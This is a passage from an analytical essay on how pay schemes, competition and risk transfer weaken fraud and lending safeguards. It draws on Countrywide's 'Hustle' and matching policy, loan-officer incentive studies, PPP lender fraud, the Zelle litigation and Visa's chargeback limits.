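Apple's need to defend its commission gave it another reason to advertise safety. It published its first annual fraud figures in May 2021, during the Epic trial. iDrop News' *The App Store’s $2.2 Billion Line in the Sand* observes that these announcements also help sell the App Store against rival marketplaces. Apple therefore has a reason to do real work against fraud and to respond when journalists find something embarrassing, but much less reason to publish an estimate of the harmful apps it misses, which would let outsiders check its safety claims.

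Google's store offers a rough comparison with Apple's, because Android has long let people install apps from outside it. The January test found similar numbers of nudify apps in the two stores, and most of the ones in Apple's store were also in Google's. This suggests that exclusive control made little difference here, although the test didn't use a random sample and Google's store also dominates its market.

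Google is moving closer to Apple's model. In August 2025 it announced that developers would have to verify their identity before people could install their apps on most Android phones, even from outside Google's store. It planned to start in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and expand from 2027. Google said it had found more than 50 times as much malware in apps from the open internet as in its own store. F-Droid, a volunteer-run store for open-source apps, objected that the rule would give Google control over software it doesn't distribute. Google later promised a way for experienced users to install unverified apps.

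Identity checks should make it harder for banned developers to return under new names, as banned Cash App customers could do using the same phone number. But these checks don't test what an app does. Google began tightening identity checks for developers in its app store in 2023, and researchers still found 55 nudify apps there in 2026.

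## Lenders that paid staff by loan volume

A bank loses money when it lends to people who can't repay, so before approving a loan it checks the applicant's income, debts, credit history and any property that would secure the loan. This safeguard is called underwriting. A false positive is a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a miss is an approved applicant who defaults.

Suppose a bank earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $4,000 on one that defaults. Under the threshold formula, it should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 1,000/5,000, or 20%. Now suppose the bank pays its loan officer $50 for each approved loan, whether or not the borrower repays. An officer who cares only about pay should approve everyone. A platform can be in much the same position as the officer when scammers pay it for ads. But the bank does want to refuse bad borrowers, so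 its interests conflict with those of its own employee.

Banks still have a reason to pay loan officers by volume. An officer on a fixed salary earns no more for finding new customers or working faster, and may turn down borderline applicants because nobody gets blamed for refusing a loan.

### Countrywide's "High-Speed Swim Lane"

Countrywide was one of the largest mortgage lenders in the United States. Its Full Spectrum Lending division made subprime loans, which carry a higher risk of default. When investors stopped buying these loans in 2007, Countrywide reorganised the division to make safer loans for sale to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. That August it introduced a faster approval process called the High-Speed Swim Lane, or "the Hustle", which it expanded in October and ended the following May.

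Most of the public record comes from a lawsuit that Edward O'Donnell, a former Countrywide vice president, filed in February 2012 and the US government later joined. The government alleged that loans were supposed to "move forward, never backward" and that Countrywide had removed the quality-control "toll gates" that could slow them down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sues BofA, calling loan fraud ‘brazen’* (2012).

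The most important of these was the underwriter, who judged whether a borrower could repay. The new process removed underwriters even from many stated-income loans, where borrowers declare what they earn. Their work went to loan processors, clerks whom the company had previously considered unqualified even to answer borrowers' questions. The Press Herald adds that processors no longer had to fill in worksheets that helped them assess borrowers' stated incomes. Countrywide also changed staff pay to reward only the volume of loans, which gave the people now responsible for stopping bad loans a financial reason to let them through.

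Meanwhile, according to the complaint as the Associated Press (2012) described it, Countrywide was telling Fannie and Freddie that its standards were getting tighter.

*Brief for Plaintiff-Appellee* (U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York, 2015) says that several employees warned managers about the process, and that internal quality reviews found high rates of defective loans "month after month". Countrywide responded by extending the process to more offices and riskier types of loan. If that is right, managers had measurements of the harm and went ahead anyway. That would make it an open decision inside the company more than gradual drift, though one hidden from the buyers of the loans.

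### The verdict and the appeal

In October 2013 a jury found Countrywide, its owner Bank of America, and Rebecca Mairone, the division's chief operating officer, liable for fraud. Bank of America replied that the verdict concerned "a single Countrywide program that lasted several months" and ended before the bank bought Countrywide, according to Frontline's *Bank of America Liable for Mortgage “Hustle” Program*. Mairone's lawyer said "there was no fraud".

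The following July, Judge Jed Rakoff ordered the companies to pay $1.27 billion and Mairone $1 million. Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2014) reported that he based the companies' penalty on 17,611 loans for which Fannie and Freddie had paid nearly $3 billion. The government had asked for $2.1 billion. Steptoe's *Judge Rakoff orders Bank of America to pay $1.3 billion* explains that Rakoff reduced the total because the government's own witness had found that 57% of the loans were not materially defective. He still concluded that the defendants had been ready to give up reasonable checks on loan quality "in favor of volume, speed, and profits".

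The witness's figure implies that 43% of the loans, or about 7,600, were materially defective. That rate is very high, but the count is well below the "tens of thousands" of defective loans in the government's brief. "Defective" means that a loan fell short of what its buyers had been promised, and many of the borrowers may have kept up their payments.

It's also unclear how much the new process worsened the loans. Bank of America wanted to show the jury that Countrywide's other loans were just as poor, but Rakoff excluded the evidence. The government argued that selling other bad loans was no defence to lying about these. That seems right as an answer to a fraud charge, but excluding the evidence left the trial without a comparison group. If the bank was correct, the toll gates may not have been stopping many bad loans.

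In May 2016 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the verdict and the penalties. *United States ex rel. O'Donnell v. Countrywide Home Loans, Inc* (2016) addresses when a broken promise becomes fraud. The court imagined a manufacturer that agrees to supply parts of a certain quality for five years and means to do so. Later it runs into production trouble and knowingly ships bad parts without saying anything. The court held that this is a deliberate breach of contract, and that it would be fraud only if the manufacturer had signed without intending to keep its promise or had lied about the parts in some other way.

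Countrywide had promised Fannie and Freddie loans of "investment quality" in contracts signed before the Hustle began. The government offered no evidence that anyone intended to break the promise when Countrywide made it, and it didn't identify any false statement outside the contracts. So the case failed as a matter of law.

The court said the government's proof "shows only post-contractual intentional breach" of the promises. It did not find that the loans were good or that managers thought they were. But a court hearing this kind of appeal has to read the evidence in favour of the side that won at trial, so the judges did not independently confirm the government's facts. They left open whether keeping quiet about bad loans could itself be fraud, and whether Rakoff should have let the jury hear the evidence he excluded.

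*Bad Hustle* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) reports that some observers wondered whether the ruling would make it harder to hold banks accountable, while others read it as narrow. The narrow reading fits better for judging what happened to Countrywide's safeguards, because the court's objection did not concern underwriting.

### A bank that tried volume pay on half its officers

Countrywide changed its checks, staff and pay together during a housing crash, and it also had a policy of matching competitors' loan terms, so even complete records of its defects couldn't show how many were due to pay. A 2005 pilot programme at another large American bank gives a better estimate of the effect of pay. The bank moved about half the small-business loan officers in its New England division to pay based on loan volume and kept the others on salary. Agarwal and Ben-David (2018), in *Loan prospecting and the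 loss of soft information*, found that the officers on volume pay made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 24%.

These officers received 80% of their old salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the dollar value of their loans, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how fast they made decisions. As a safeguard, officers lost their eligibility if a later review found unsatisfactory underwriting in more than 5% of their approvals.

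An officer's group depended on which of two personnel computer systems, left over from a merger, held the officer's records. This assignment wasn't random, but the groups' applications and loans had looked alike in 2004. Agarwal and Ben-David compared how each group's results changed between 2004 and 2005, which removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as a change in the economy. Their data cover more than 30,000 applications and 130 officers.

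The bank had hoped officers would find new customers, but the number and quality of applications barely changed. Officers on volume pay approved 59% of applications, compared with 44% to 51% in the salaried groups. They also approved more than the customer had asked for in 17% of their loans, up from about 3.5%.

Among salaried officers in 2005, 4.3% of loans defaulted within a year, meaning they became at least 90 days overdue. Volume pay raised that rate by 1.2 percentage points, or 28%. (The study's summary gives 24%, which matches a simpler comparison of 5.2% with 4.2%.) For every 100 loans salaried officers made, 4.3 defaulted, while officers on volume pay made 131 loans, of which 7.2 defaulted. If the extra defaults all came from the extra loans, about 9% of those loans defaulted, twice the usual rate, but some of the increase in defaults came from making loans larger. Most of the extra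 borrowers were still paying after a year, and the study doesn't calculate whether the extra lending lost money overall.

The result is more worrying because the loans looked no riskier on paper. Approved applicants had the same average credit scores as before and paid the same interest rates. The difference was in what economists call soft information, such as an officer's sense from an interview that a shop is about to lose its main customer. Officers paid by volume gave credit scores nearly twice as much weight in their decisions, while their own ratings of applicants, which include such impressions, had almost no effect. They seem to have ignored their doubts whenever the file looked acceptable.

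A manager watching only credit scores would not have noticed the problem. Agarwal and Ben-David used the 2004 loans to build a model that predicts defaults. It worked for the 2005 loans made by salaried officers, but not for those made by officers paid by volume. The 5% limit on poor underwriting didn't prevent the problem, perhaps because a later reviewer sees the file without meeting the customer.

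The bank's risk department tracked the pilot every month, and in early 2006 it told managers that defaults were higher than expected. The managers then returned everyone to fixed salaries. The bank had kept all these loans instead of selling them, so it bore the losses, and it had a salaried group to compare against.

The pilot still changed more than pay, since it also told officers to look for new business and rewarded fast decisions.

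### An experiment with pay alone

The clearest evidence comes from India, where Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, paid experienced loan officers in different ways to judge the same kind of applications. The 206 officers came from several commercial banks and made 14,369 decisions, using the real files of small businesses that had applied for loans of about $3,000 to $10,000. In each session, an officer judged six files: four from borrowers who had repaid, one from a borrower who had defaulted, and one from an applicant the original lender had refused.

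The researchers assigned the pay scheme at random. In the baseline scheme, an officer earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that the borrower had repaid, nothing for approving one that had defaulted, and 10 rupees for declining, so approving paid more on average when the chance of repayment was above 50%. A second scheme paid a bonus for every approval. The third rewarded officers for approving good loans and penalized them for approving loans that had defaulted.

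Cole and colleagues found that loan officers approved 71% of applications under the baseline scheme and about 8 percentage points more when paid by volume. The extra approvals included both good and bad borrowers, as they would if a bank raised its threshold for blocking applications.

Officers facing penalties became 11 percentage points less likely to approve the loans that had defaulted, while their total approvals fell only slightly. Profit per approved loan rose by $149 to $176, or about 3% of a typical loan. The officers seem to have done this by reading more of each file. When each extra section cost 3 rupees to open, they bought about one more section per application.

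Officers also had to rate each applicant's creditworthiness from 0 to 100. These ratings didn't affect their pay, and the researchers told them that nobody would review the scores. Officers on volume pay still gave more favourable ratings, by as much as 0.16 standard deviations in the main analysis, though the paper's introduction puts the figure at up to 0.3. They may have read less carefully and missed warning signs, felt uneasy about approving someone they had rated badly, or persuaded themselves that the loans were good. In any of these cases, a bank with this pay scheme could hold worse loans while its own records rate them as safer.

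Officers paid by volume still refused about one application in five, even though approving everything would have earned them the most. Cole and colleagues attribute this to the officers' concern for their careers and reputations. Such concerns are probably stronger in a real job than in a one-hour session, but the financial incentive is probably stronger too, since a typical session paid only about one and a half times an hour's wages. Paying officers three months later weakened the effect of the penalties. The experiment is therefore good evidence that volume pay causes worse approvals, but much weaker evidence of how much worse they would be at a working bank.

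### Changing the data until the loan passes

One remedy is to have a computer make the decision by applying a fixed cut-off, but loan officers can still get around it by manipulating the data behind the ratings. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) found that officers did this at a large European bank, based on almost a quarter of a million consumer loan applications.

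The bank's software rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 and automatically rejected anyone whose rating was worse than the cut-off. Officers couldn't override a rejection or add their own impressions. But they typed in the applicant's income, costs, assets and debts, and after a rejection they could change those numbers and ask for a new rating. The bank paid them a bonus of up to 25% of salary that depended on the loans they made but not on defaults. It also ranked them against each other at least once a week.

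*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013), an earlier version of the study, describes one application from May 2009. The customer wanted €4,000, earned €1,900 a month and already owed €23,000. The application failed because its rating was 12 and the cut-off was 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and lowered the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then cancelled it and entered debts of €19,000, but the application failed again. The officer put the debts back to €10,000 and made the loan.

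Most re-entries were less blatant, and many could have been honest corrections. A change in the bank's policy helps to distinguish those from manipulation. In January 2009, worried about the economy, the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left officers' sales targets the same. Officers then made an average of 0.83 more attempts than before on applications first rated 12, which used to pass and now failed. They mostly made fewer attempts on those rated 15 or worse, presumably because they now thought them hopeless. There is no reason for typing errors to cluster among applications that just missed the cut-off, or for that cluster to move when the cut-off changes.

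Loans that took several attempts defaulted more often than others with the same final rating, but only at the cut-off. Honest corrections should make the rating more accurate.

| Loans that defaulted within a year | One or two attempts | More than two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| At the cut-off of 14, before January 2009 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| At the cut-off of 11, from January 2009 | 7.83% | 10.11% |
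| All loans, before January 2009 | 2.16% | 3.33% |
| All loans, from January 2009 | 2.28% | 3.67% |

Berg and colleagues also found that the first rating predicted defaults, but the improvement between the first and last attempts did not. Defaults were more common when officers re-entered data quickly and when they reduced an applicant's debts or costs. Officers could make those reductions by leaving something out, whereas they needed a document to add income.

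In the table's first column, loans that only just passed the stricter cut-off in one or two attempts defaulted slightly more often than those that only just passed the looser one, even though their ratings were three grades better. The recession probably explains much of this. But the column may also include some manipulated loans, since two attempts are enough to change a number once.

The bank's own staff learned to beat its check, so an applicant could fail and still get the loan. The cut-off therefore stopped fewer risky borrowers than it appeared to. Anyone checking only the policy would have concluded that protection had improved, because the rules contained no manual override and the bank changed the cut-off only once, to make it stricter. The safeguard weakened even though the bank never loosened its settings, as happens when fraudsters learn to beat a filter.

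Banning overrides may have made the problem harder to see. An officer who overrides a rejection normally leaves a record, which managers can count and compare with later defaults. At this bank, the official systems kept only the last attempt. One risk-management system stored every attempt, but the risk department rarely used it and most officers didn't know it did so. With fairly little work, the bank could have exposed the practice by counting how many loans at the cut-off had failed on an earlier attempt.

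The bank checked the documents for a random sample of loans, so an officer who lied about income risked getting caught. This may be why officers preferred to understate debts. The 2020 version of the study estimates that the incentives behind the manipulation lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. It also reports that the practice was widespread and that low-performing officers manipulated more towards the end of the year, as we would expect if they were trying to reach an annual target.

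### From loan officers to product teams

The three studies make it much more plausible that volume pay worsened Countrywide's loans, but they don't show by how much. In India and New England, officers on volume pay approved more bad loans while their banks' formal checks stayed in place. Countrywide also removed checks, and none of the studies separates the effect of removing them from the effect of volume pay or tests whether each makes the other worse. The European study shows how officers with sales targets respond to a cut-off, but they all had the same type of bonus, so we can only infer that officers on a fixed salary would have manipulated less.

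Applying these findings to a team that runs a payment app or an advertising platform requires further inference. A loan officer approves one customer at a time and collects the bonus personally. If a team of 20 shares a $10,000 bonus for reaching a conversion target, an engineer who loosens a check to reach it receives only $500. That should weaken the financial temptation, and colleagues may object to the change. But the engineer can change the check for a million customers at once.

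Money also wasn't the only pressure on the loan officers. Frequent rankings like the European bank's could have a similar effect on a product team, whose members may care more about promotion than about the bonus. In India, career concerns seem to have made officers more careful, but that depends on what gets people promoted. In a company that celebrates growth, ambition could lead staff to loosen checks.

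Product teams rarely enter a customer's debts, but they can retest a change that failed. Suppose a change that raises fraud too much still has a 20% chance of passing an A/B test. If the team tests three slightly different versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The company's standard for each test hasn't changed, but if it keeps only the passing result, the launch's reviewers won't know about the failures.

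None of the studies measured a team with a shared target, so their effect sizes shouldn't be used to predict how such a team would behave. The direction of the effect probably carries over wherever staff get credit for growth and someone else deals with the harm. At Meta, for example, the enforcement team wanted to check with colleagues in ad growth before closing accounts that broke the rules, even though nobody has suggested that the enforcement team earned commission on those accounts.

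## Matching a rival's looser standard and passing on the losses

Even a company that pays its staff sensibly can come under pressure to loosen a check when a competitor loosens its own. Suppose Ana's payment app asks new users for a selfie and a rival app has stopped asking for one. Some people who would have put up with the selfie now sign up with the rival instead, and the managers of Ana's app have to decide whether to drop the selfie too.

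### Why two firms both loosen

The table shows the yearly profit of Ana's app, in millions of dollars, for each combination of choices. The numbers are invented, and the same ones apply to the rival.

| | Rival is strict | Rival is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's app is strict | 10 | 6 |
| Ana's app is loose | 13 | 9 |

Loosening raises the app's profit from 10 to 13 if the rival is strict, and from 6 to 9 if the rival is loose. Because loosening adds 3 either way, both firms do it and earn 9 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had stayed strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if the managers all dislike fraud.

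If a loose firm has to pay 4 for the harm it causes, it earns 9 against a strict rival, where a strict firm would earn 10, and 5 against a loose rival, where a strict firm would earn 6. Being strict now earns 1 more whatever the rival does. The charge has to be more than 3 for this to work. A charge of 2 would leave both firms loose, earning 7 each. A fine of 40 works like a charge of 4 if the firm expects a 10% chance of paying it, but like a charge of 2 if it expects a 5% chance.

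Firms that compete year after year might stay strict without any charge. Suppose each expects the other to respond to loosening by loosening for good. Then loosening gains a firm 3 this year and costs it 1 in every later year, which isn't worth it if the firm values a dollar next year at more than 75 cents today. Most companies do, so this sounds easy. But each firm has to notice quickly when the other loosens, and companies keep their blocking thresholds secret. With ten firms instead of two, one defector may be enough to set the rest off. (Some AI companies' safety frameworks let them relax a safeguard if a rival releases a comparably risky model without it.)

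The game also assumes that the check is worth having. If the selfie stops almost no fraud, the rival was right to drop it, and competition has removed a needless check.

### Countrywide's matching policy

The clearest documented case of matching is Countrywide, the mortgage lender that removed checkpoints from its approval process in 2007. In June 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Countrywide's former chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, and two other executives. The SEC alleged that Countrywide had a "supermarket" or "matching" strategy of matching any loan a competitor offered, even when the competitor was mainly a subprime lender and the loan fell outside Countrywide's own written guidelines.

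A lender that copies several rivals can end up making a looser loan than any of them. For example, three rivals might each take a different risk and be careful about everything else, while the lender copies all three risks.

| Lender | Down payment | Proof of income | Minimum credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival A | None | Required | 700 |
| Rival B | 20% | Not required | 700 |
| Rival C | 20% | Required | 580 |
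| Lender copying the loosest feature of each | None | Not required | 580 |

If a careful loan has a 2% chance of default and each loose feature doubles it, three rivals with one loose feature each have a default rate of 4%, and a lender that copies all three features has a rate of 16%. The copier's salespeople can defend each feature by pointing to a competitor that already offers it. If the three rivals then match the copier, its loan becomes the standard.

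A lender that matched only whole loans would avoid this, because even with a wide range, none of its loans would be looser than one a rival offered. The SEC alleged that Countrywide combined risks, adding reduced paperwork to low credit scores and to second mortgages that let borrowers put nothing down. According to the SEC's complaint, Countrywide's chief risk officer, John McMurray, warned in February 2007 that matching could look like letting the lender with the most liberal guidelines set Countrywide's risk standards.

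Time (2009) asked when keeping up with the competition is illegal. Matching competitors usually isn't illegal in itself, but the SEC charged that the three executives misled investors by presenting Countrywide as a mostly prime lender that had avoided its competitors' excesses. Mozilo denied wrongdoing, and all three settled in October 2010 without admitting or denying the allegations. Mozilo's settlement was $67.5 million, though SEC Actions' *The Countrywide Settlement* calls that total somewhat overstated because most of the $45 million in disgorgement went to settle private litigation. The SEC alleged that he made over $139 million in profits from selling shares.

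Because the case settled, no trial examined how much matching had worsened the loans. The documents are much better evidence that Countrywide had the matching policy than of how many defaults the policy caused.

### Loans that were easy to sell

Countrywide could afford to match its rivals' looser standards partly because it sold most of its loans. Lenders commonly sold mortgages to be bundled into securities for investors, a process called securitisation. In the game, passing on the risk of default reduces a lender's losses from loose standards.

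*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) tested whether this made lenders careless. Lenders could sell a subprime loan more easily if the borrower's credit score was at least 620. Borrowers who score 619 and 621 are practically the same, so if lenders treat them alike, their loans should default at about the same rate. The study looked at loans with little documentation, where a lender learns most by asking its own questions. Among loans that lenders had sold, those just above the cut-off defaulted roughly 10% to 25% more often than those just below it.

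That is the reverse of what you would expect from the credit scores. Keys and colleagues argue that lenders looked carefully into borrowers at 619 because they might be stuck with the loan, but didn't bother at 621 because they expected to sell it. For the loans they expected to sell, lenders skipped soft information, which loan officers in New England also stopped using when they were paid by volume.

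Bubb and Kaufman explain the jump differently in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*. They trace the cut-off to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's guidelines for lenders on how carefully to check applicants. The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis* adds that the two companies published research in the 1990s linking about half of defaults to borrowers with credit scores below 620.

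On this account, defaults would jump at 620 even if lenders kept every loan. Suppose a careful check costs $300 and prevents a fifth of defaults, each of which costs the lender $30,000. The check pays for itself only if the borrower's chance of default is above 5%, because at 5% it saves an average of 0.2 × 0.05 × $30,000 = $300. A sensible lender would therefore check only borrowers above that risk. If it used a score of 620 as the cutoff, borrowers just above it would default more often than those just below, only because the lender hadn't checked them.

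Loan records give this some support. The published version of *Securitization and moral hazard* reports that lenders changed their screening at such cut-offs even where the chance of selling the loan didn't change, and concludes that the earlier evidence "has been misinterpreted". According to Bubb and Kaufman (2011), Keys and his co-authors replied that this analysis wrongly pooled loans sold to private investors with loans sold to Fannie and Freddie, and that investors used the 620 rule only for low-documentation loans.

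*Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) compared loans that lenders sold with loans that banks kept. It found that screening of low-documentation subprime loans depended on how often lenders sold loans and how long a sale took. The time matters because a lender that has to hold a loan for months risks a default before the sale.

The critics weaken the evidence from this one natural experiment, but they don't show that selling loans was harmless. It seems reasonable to accept that loan sales had a modest effect in low-documentation subprime lending, and to doubt that the jump at a credit score of 620 explains the whole mortgage crisis.

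Buyers might have protected themselves by insisting on careful lending, but many relied on credit ratings instead. The rating agencies were competing in a similar way, because the issuer of a security paid for its rating and could take the business to another agency. An internal paper at Moody's, one of the largest agencies, said that the company had struggled for years with the conflict between winning business and protecting its reputation for accuracy. "Ratings quality has surprisingly few friends," it said, since issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades.

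### Relief loans with no losses for the lender

During the pandemic, the US government's Paycheck Protection Program offered $793 billion in loans to small businesses and forgave them if the borrower spent the money mainly on wages. Private lenders processed the applications and had almost nothing to lose from a bad loan, because the Small Business Administration (SBA) guaranteed the loans in full. The SBA also paid lenders a fee for each loan, which was $2,500 on a $20,000 loan made in 2021.

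Apart from the risk of legal trouble, the lender was in the same position as a loan officer paid by volume. *"We Are Not the Fraud Police"*, a December 2022 staff report from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, quotes a staff member at the online lender Kabbage as writing that the difference from the company's ordinary lending was that "the risk here is not ours". The report also found that Blueacorn, which processed applications for lenders, received over $1 billion in fees and spent less than 1% of that on preventing fraud.

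In an internal email, Kabbage's head of policy blamed the SBA's rules for the fraud, which was partly fair. The rules let lenders rely on what borrowers certified about themselves, because Congress wanted the money to reach businesses before they closed. But lenders were free to check more. In 2024 Kabbage's successor settled federal claims that Kabbage had inflated loans and neglected fraud checks, with no finding of liability.

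The subcommittee picked its companies because they looked bad, so its report can't show how common the problem was. In *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023) examined loan records from across the programme. They looked for unregistered businesses, several businesses at one home address, implausibly high pay per employee, and job numbers that didn't match what the borrower had told another relief programme. All four signs were concentrated among certain online lenders, and seven further measures showed the same pattern. Suspicious lending by online lenders in 2021 was four times its level at the start of the programme. The government forgave suspicious loans about as often as other loans.

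A suspicious loan isn't necessarily fraudulent, since plenty of people do run two small businesses from one house. Some of the difference between lenders may also come from where fraudsters chose to apply. That does little to excuse the lenders, because fraudsters would naturally choose the ones with weak checks.

This kind of choice can weaken protection across a market even if no company changes its standards. Suppose 20% of a loose lender's loans are suspicious, compared with 5% at strict lenders. If the loose lender's market share grows from 10% to 40%, the suspicious share of all loans rises from 6.5% to 11%. Online lenders did gain a lot of market share during the programme.

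Online lenders also reached people whom banks had neglected. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, found that Black-owned firms got their relief loans mainly from automated online lenders. Traditional banks also lent more to these firms once they automated. Quick, automated approval therefore helped Black-owned firms get loans, and it didn't have to come with so much fraud, since Griffin and colleagues found the suspicious loans concentrated in only some online lenders.

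### Zelle's rush to market

Zelle lets customers of US banks send each other money within minutes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2024) alleged in a lawsuit that Bank of America, Chase and Wells Fargo saw the new payment apps as a "competitive threat". In response, Early Warning Services, which the three banks own with four others, launched Zelle in 2017. The bureau dropped its suit in March 2025, and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Early Warning that August.

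According to her complaint, quoted by Payments Dive, Early Warning "hurried Zelle to market" to fend off Venmo, PayPal and Cash App, and made it as "frictionless as possible". *NY Zelle Suit Highlights Fraud Risks Of Electronic Payments* (Ofak, Katz and Calabresi, 2025) describes the resulting weaknesses alleged in the complaint. A user could sign up with a bank account and either an email address or a phone number, and could link several addresses or numbers to the same account. Banks had to show only the first name of the other person in a payment. If a victim reported a scammer's phone number, the scammer could keep using another number linked to the same account.

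For several years, users could also register email addresses that seemed to belong to a bank or government office, and scammers often posed as such organisations. Insurance Journal (2025) describes a man who believed his electricity was about to be cut off and sent $1,477 to an account called "Coned Billing", which was not connected to the utility Con Edison.

Early Warning had allegedly developed several safeguards by July 2019 but didn't deploy them until 2023, after the CFPB and members of Congress had started investigating. Ofak and colleagues instead read the complaint as saying that the company introduced modest protections in 2019 and then removed them. The exact sequence is hard to establish because parts of the complaint are redacted. James puts customers' losses to fraud between 2019 and 2022 at more than $1 billion.

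According to the complaint, the effect of the 2023 changes was "both immediate and immense", with reported losses falling by hundreds of millions of dollars while transfers grew by billions. If that is right, Early Warning could have prevented a great deal of fraud years earlier. But a spokesperson told Payments Dive that Zelle had made dozens of updates over those four years and no abrupt change in 2023. Monthly loss figures would help settle this, because dozens of small updates should produce a gradual decline. Even a sharp fall would not prove that the 2023 changes caused it, because there is no comparison group and the banks may have improved their own checks that year.

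Zelle replies that less than 0.05% of its transactions involve any report of fraud, and Payment Expert's *Zelle's $1bn fraud lawsuit cleared to proceed* (2026) gives the company's more recent figure of 0.02%. These rates are per payment, so at 0.02%, someone who makes 50 payments a year has about a 1% chance of reporting fraud in that year, if the risk is the same for everyone. A low rate also doesn't show whether the delayed safeguards would have made it lower.

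Customers bore much of the loss. Zelle warns on its website that people who were tricked into authorising a payment may not get their money back. It expanded its reimbursement of scam victims in 2023, but the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) found that the new policy covered only a small percentage of scam claims. Zelle argues that reimbursing people too freely "invites fraudulent claims and shifts costs to legitimate users". This argument has some merit, since a bank can't easily tell a tricked customer from one who is lying.

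Scott Talbott, whose trade association represents Early Warning, told Payments Dive, "We could all but eliminate fraud, but payments would take three days." Some safeguards would slow payments, such as holding every transfer for review. But refusing to register an email address that imitates a bank's, or blocking all the phone numbers linked to a reported account, would not delay Ana when she pays her sister back for dinner.

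Competition explains Zelle's hurried launch better than it explains the alleged delay in adding safeguards. By July 2019, Zelle had been running for two years and was built into the apps of the country's biggest banks. Payments Dive notes that it's unclear why New York thinks the company held the safeguards back until 2023, though the reason may be in the redacted passages. Until those are public, outsiders can't tell whether the alleged delay was an explicit decision or the result of gradual erosion.

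The case moved to federal court in September 2025 and returned to state court in February 2026, according to Law360's *The People of The State of New York v. Early Warning Services* (2025). On 20 July 2026, Justice Phaedra Perry-Bond refused to dismiss most of it. According to Stempel's report for Reuters, she found that the state had sufficiently alleged that Early Warning put "market dominance" and convenience ahead of safety, over its banking partners' objections. She also noted that the company admits keeping the fees from fraudulent transactions.

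At this stage a judge must assume the allegations are true. Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York Court Refuses to Dismiss Attorney General's Sweeping Fraud Case* (2026) stresses that the ruling did not find that Early Warning broke the law. Early Warning said it would appeal, and accused James of "recycling claims that courts across the country have rejected as meritless".

### When customers can see the difference

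Competition can also push firms towards stricter checks. If customers can tell which payment app has more fraud and avoid it, a firm with loose checks might earn 8 instead of 13 when its rival is strict, and the rival might earn 12 instead of 6. Each firm would then earn 2 more by staying strict if its rival is strict, and 3 more if its rival is loose, even without a charge from a regulator.

The most famous evidence for this comes from Los Angeles County, which in 1998 began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that the fall in illness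 isn't good evidence that grading worked. A huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, so hospital cases later fell in neighbouring counties too, where grading hadn't changed. Inspection scores did improve, but that could be because kitchens became cleaner or because inspectors became more lenient.

Customers also have to want the stricter check. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 privately run garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at a higher rate and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Drivers could see how strict a garage was, and they preferred a lenient one because the pollution harmed other people.

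An advertiser choosing between platforms is in much the same position as the driver. Payment apps are a more hopeful case because their users can be the victims, so they have reason to prefer the safer app, but they can't tell which app is safer. Zelle advertised that it was "backed by the banks, so you know it's secure", and a customer comparing it with Cash App in 2019 could see that both were quick to join but had no good way to compare how much fraud each had.

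## Making platforms pay for harm or verify customers by law

In the game between Ana's payment app and its rival, both firms kept their checks strict once loosening them meant paying more than $3 million each for the resulting harm. Card networks and governments can charge a company for the fraud it lets through, reward it for keeping fraud low, or require it to find out who its customers are.

### Chargebacks and Visa's limit

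When Ana disputes a payment a thief made with her card, her bank refunds her and takes the money back from the merchant's bank, known as the acquirer. The acquirer then takes it from the merchant, usually with a fee on top. The merchant can contest this chargeback by sending evidence, such as proof of delivery. If the merchant has gone out of business, the acquirer bears the loss, so it has a good reason to vet merchants before signing them up.

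If the customer confirmed the payment through 3-D Secure, the cardholder's bank normally bears the loss from fraud, rather than the merchant. A merchant can therefore accept some friction at checkout in exchange for protection from chargebacks.

A merchant with high margins may still tolerate a lot of fraud, like the seller of the $80 game whose threshold was 80%. Card networks limit this. Visa's current scheme, the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program, began in April 2025. Each month, Visa divides the number of fraud reports and disputes on a merchant's online and other remote payments by the number of those payments. Under Visa's schedule, the limit for merchants fell from 2.2% to 1.5% in April 2026 in the United States, Canada, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. The limit applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month. Acquirers face a stricter test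 across all their merchants, with 0.5% classed as above standard and 0.7% as excessive.

Visa charges the acquirer $8 for each fraud report or dispute at a merchant over the limit, and the acquirer normally passes this on. Suppose the game seller takes 200,000 payments a month. It owes nothing extra with 2,999 disputes, but $24,000 with 3,000. Above the limit, the fee raises the cost of a missed fraud from $20 to $28, but this lowers the seller's blocking threshold only from 80% to 74%. The acquirer's power to close the account is a much bigger threat, since a shop that can't take cards loses most of its online sales. An acquirer close to its own limit of 0.7% may want to drop a merchant that is still well under the merchant limit of 1.5%.

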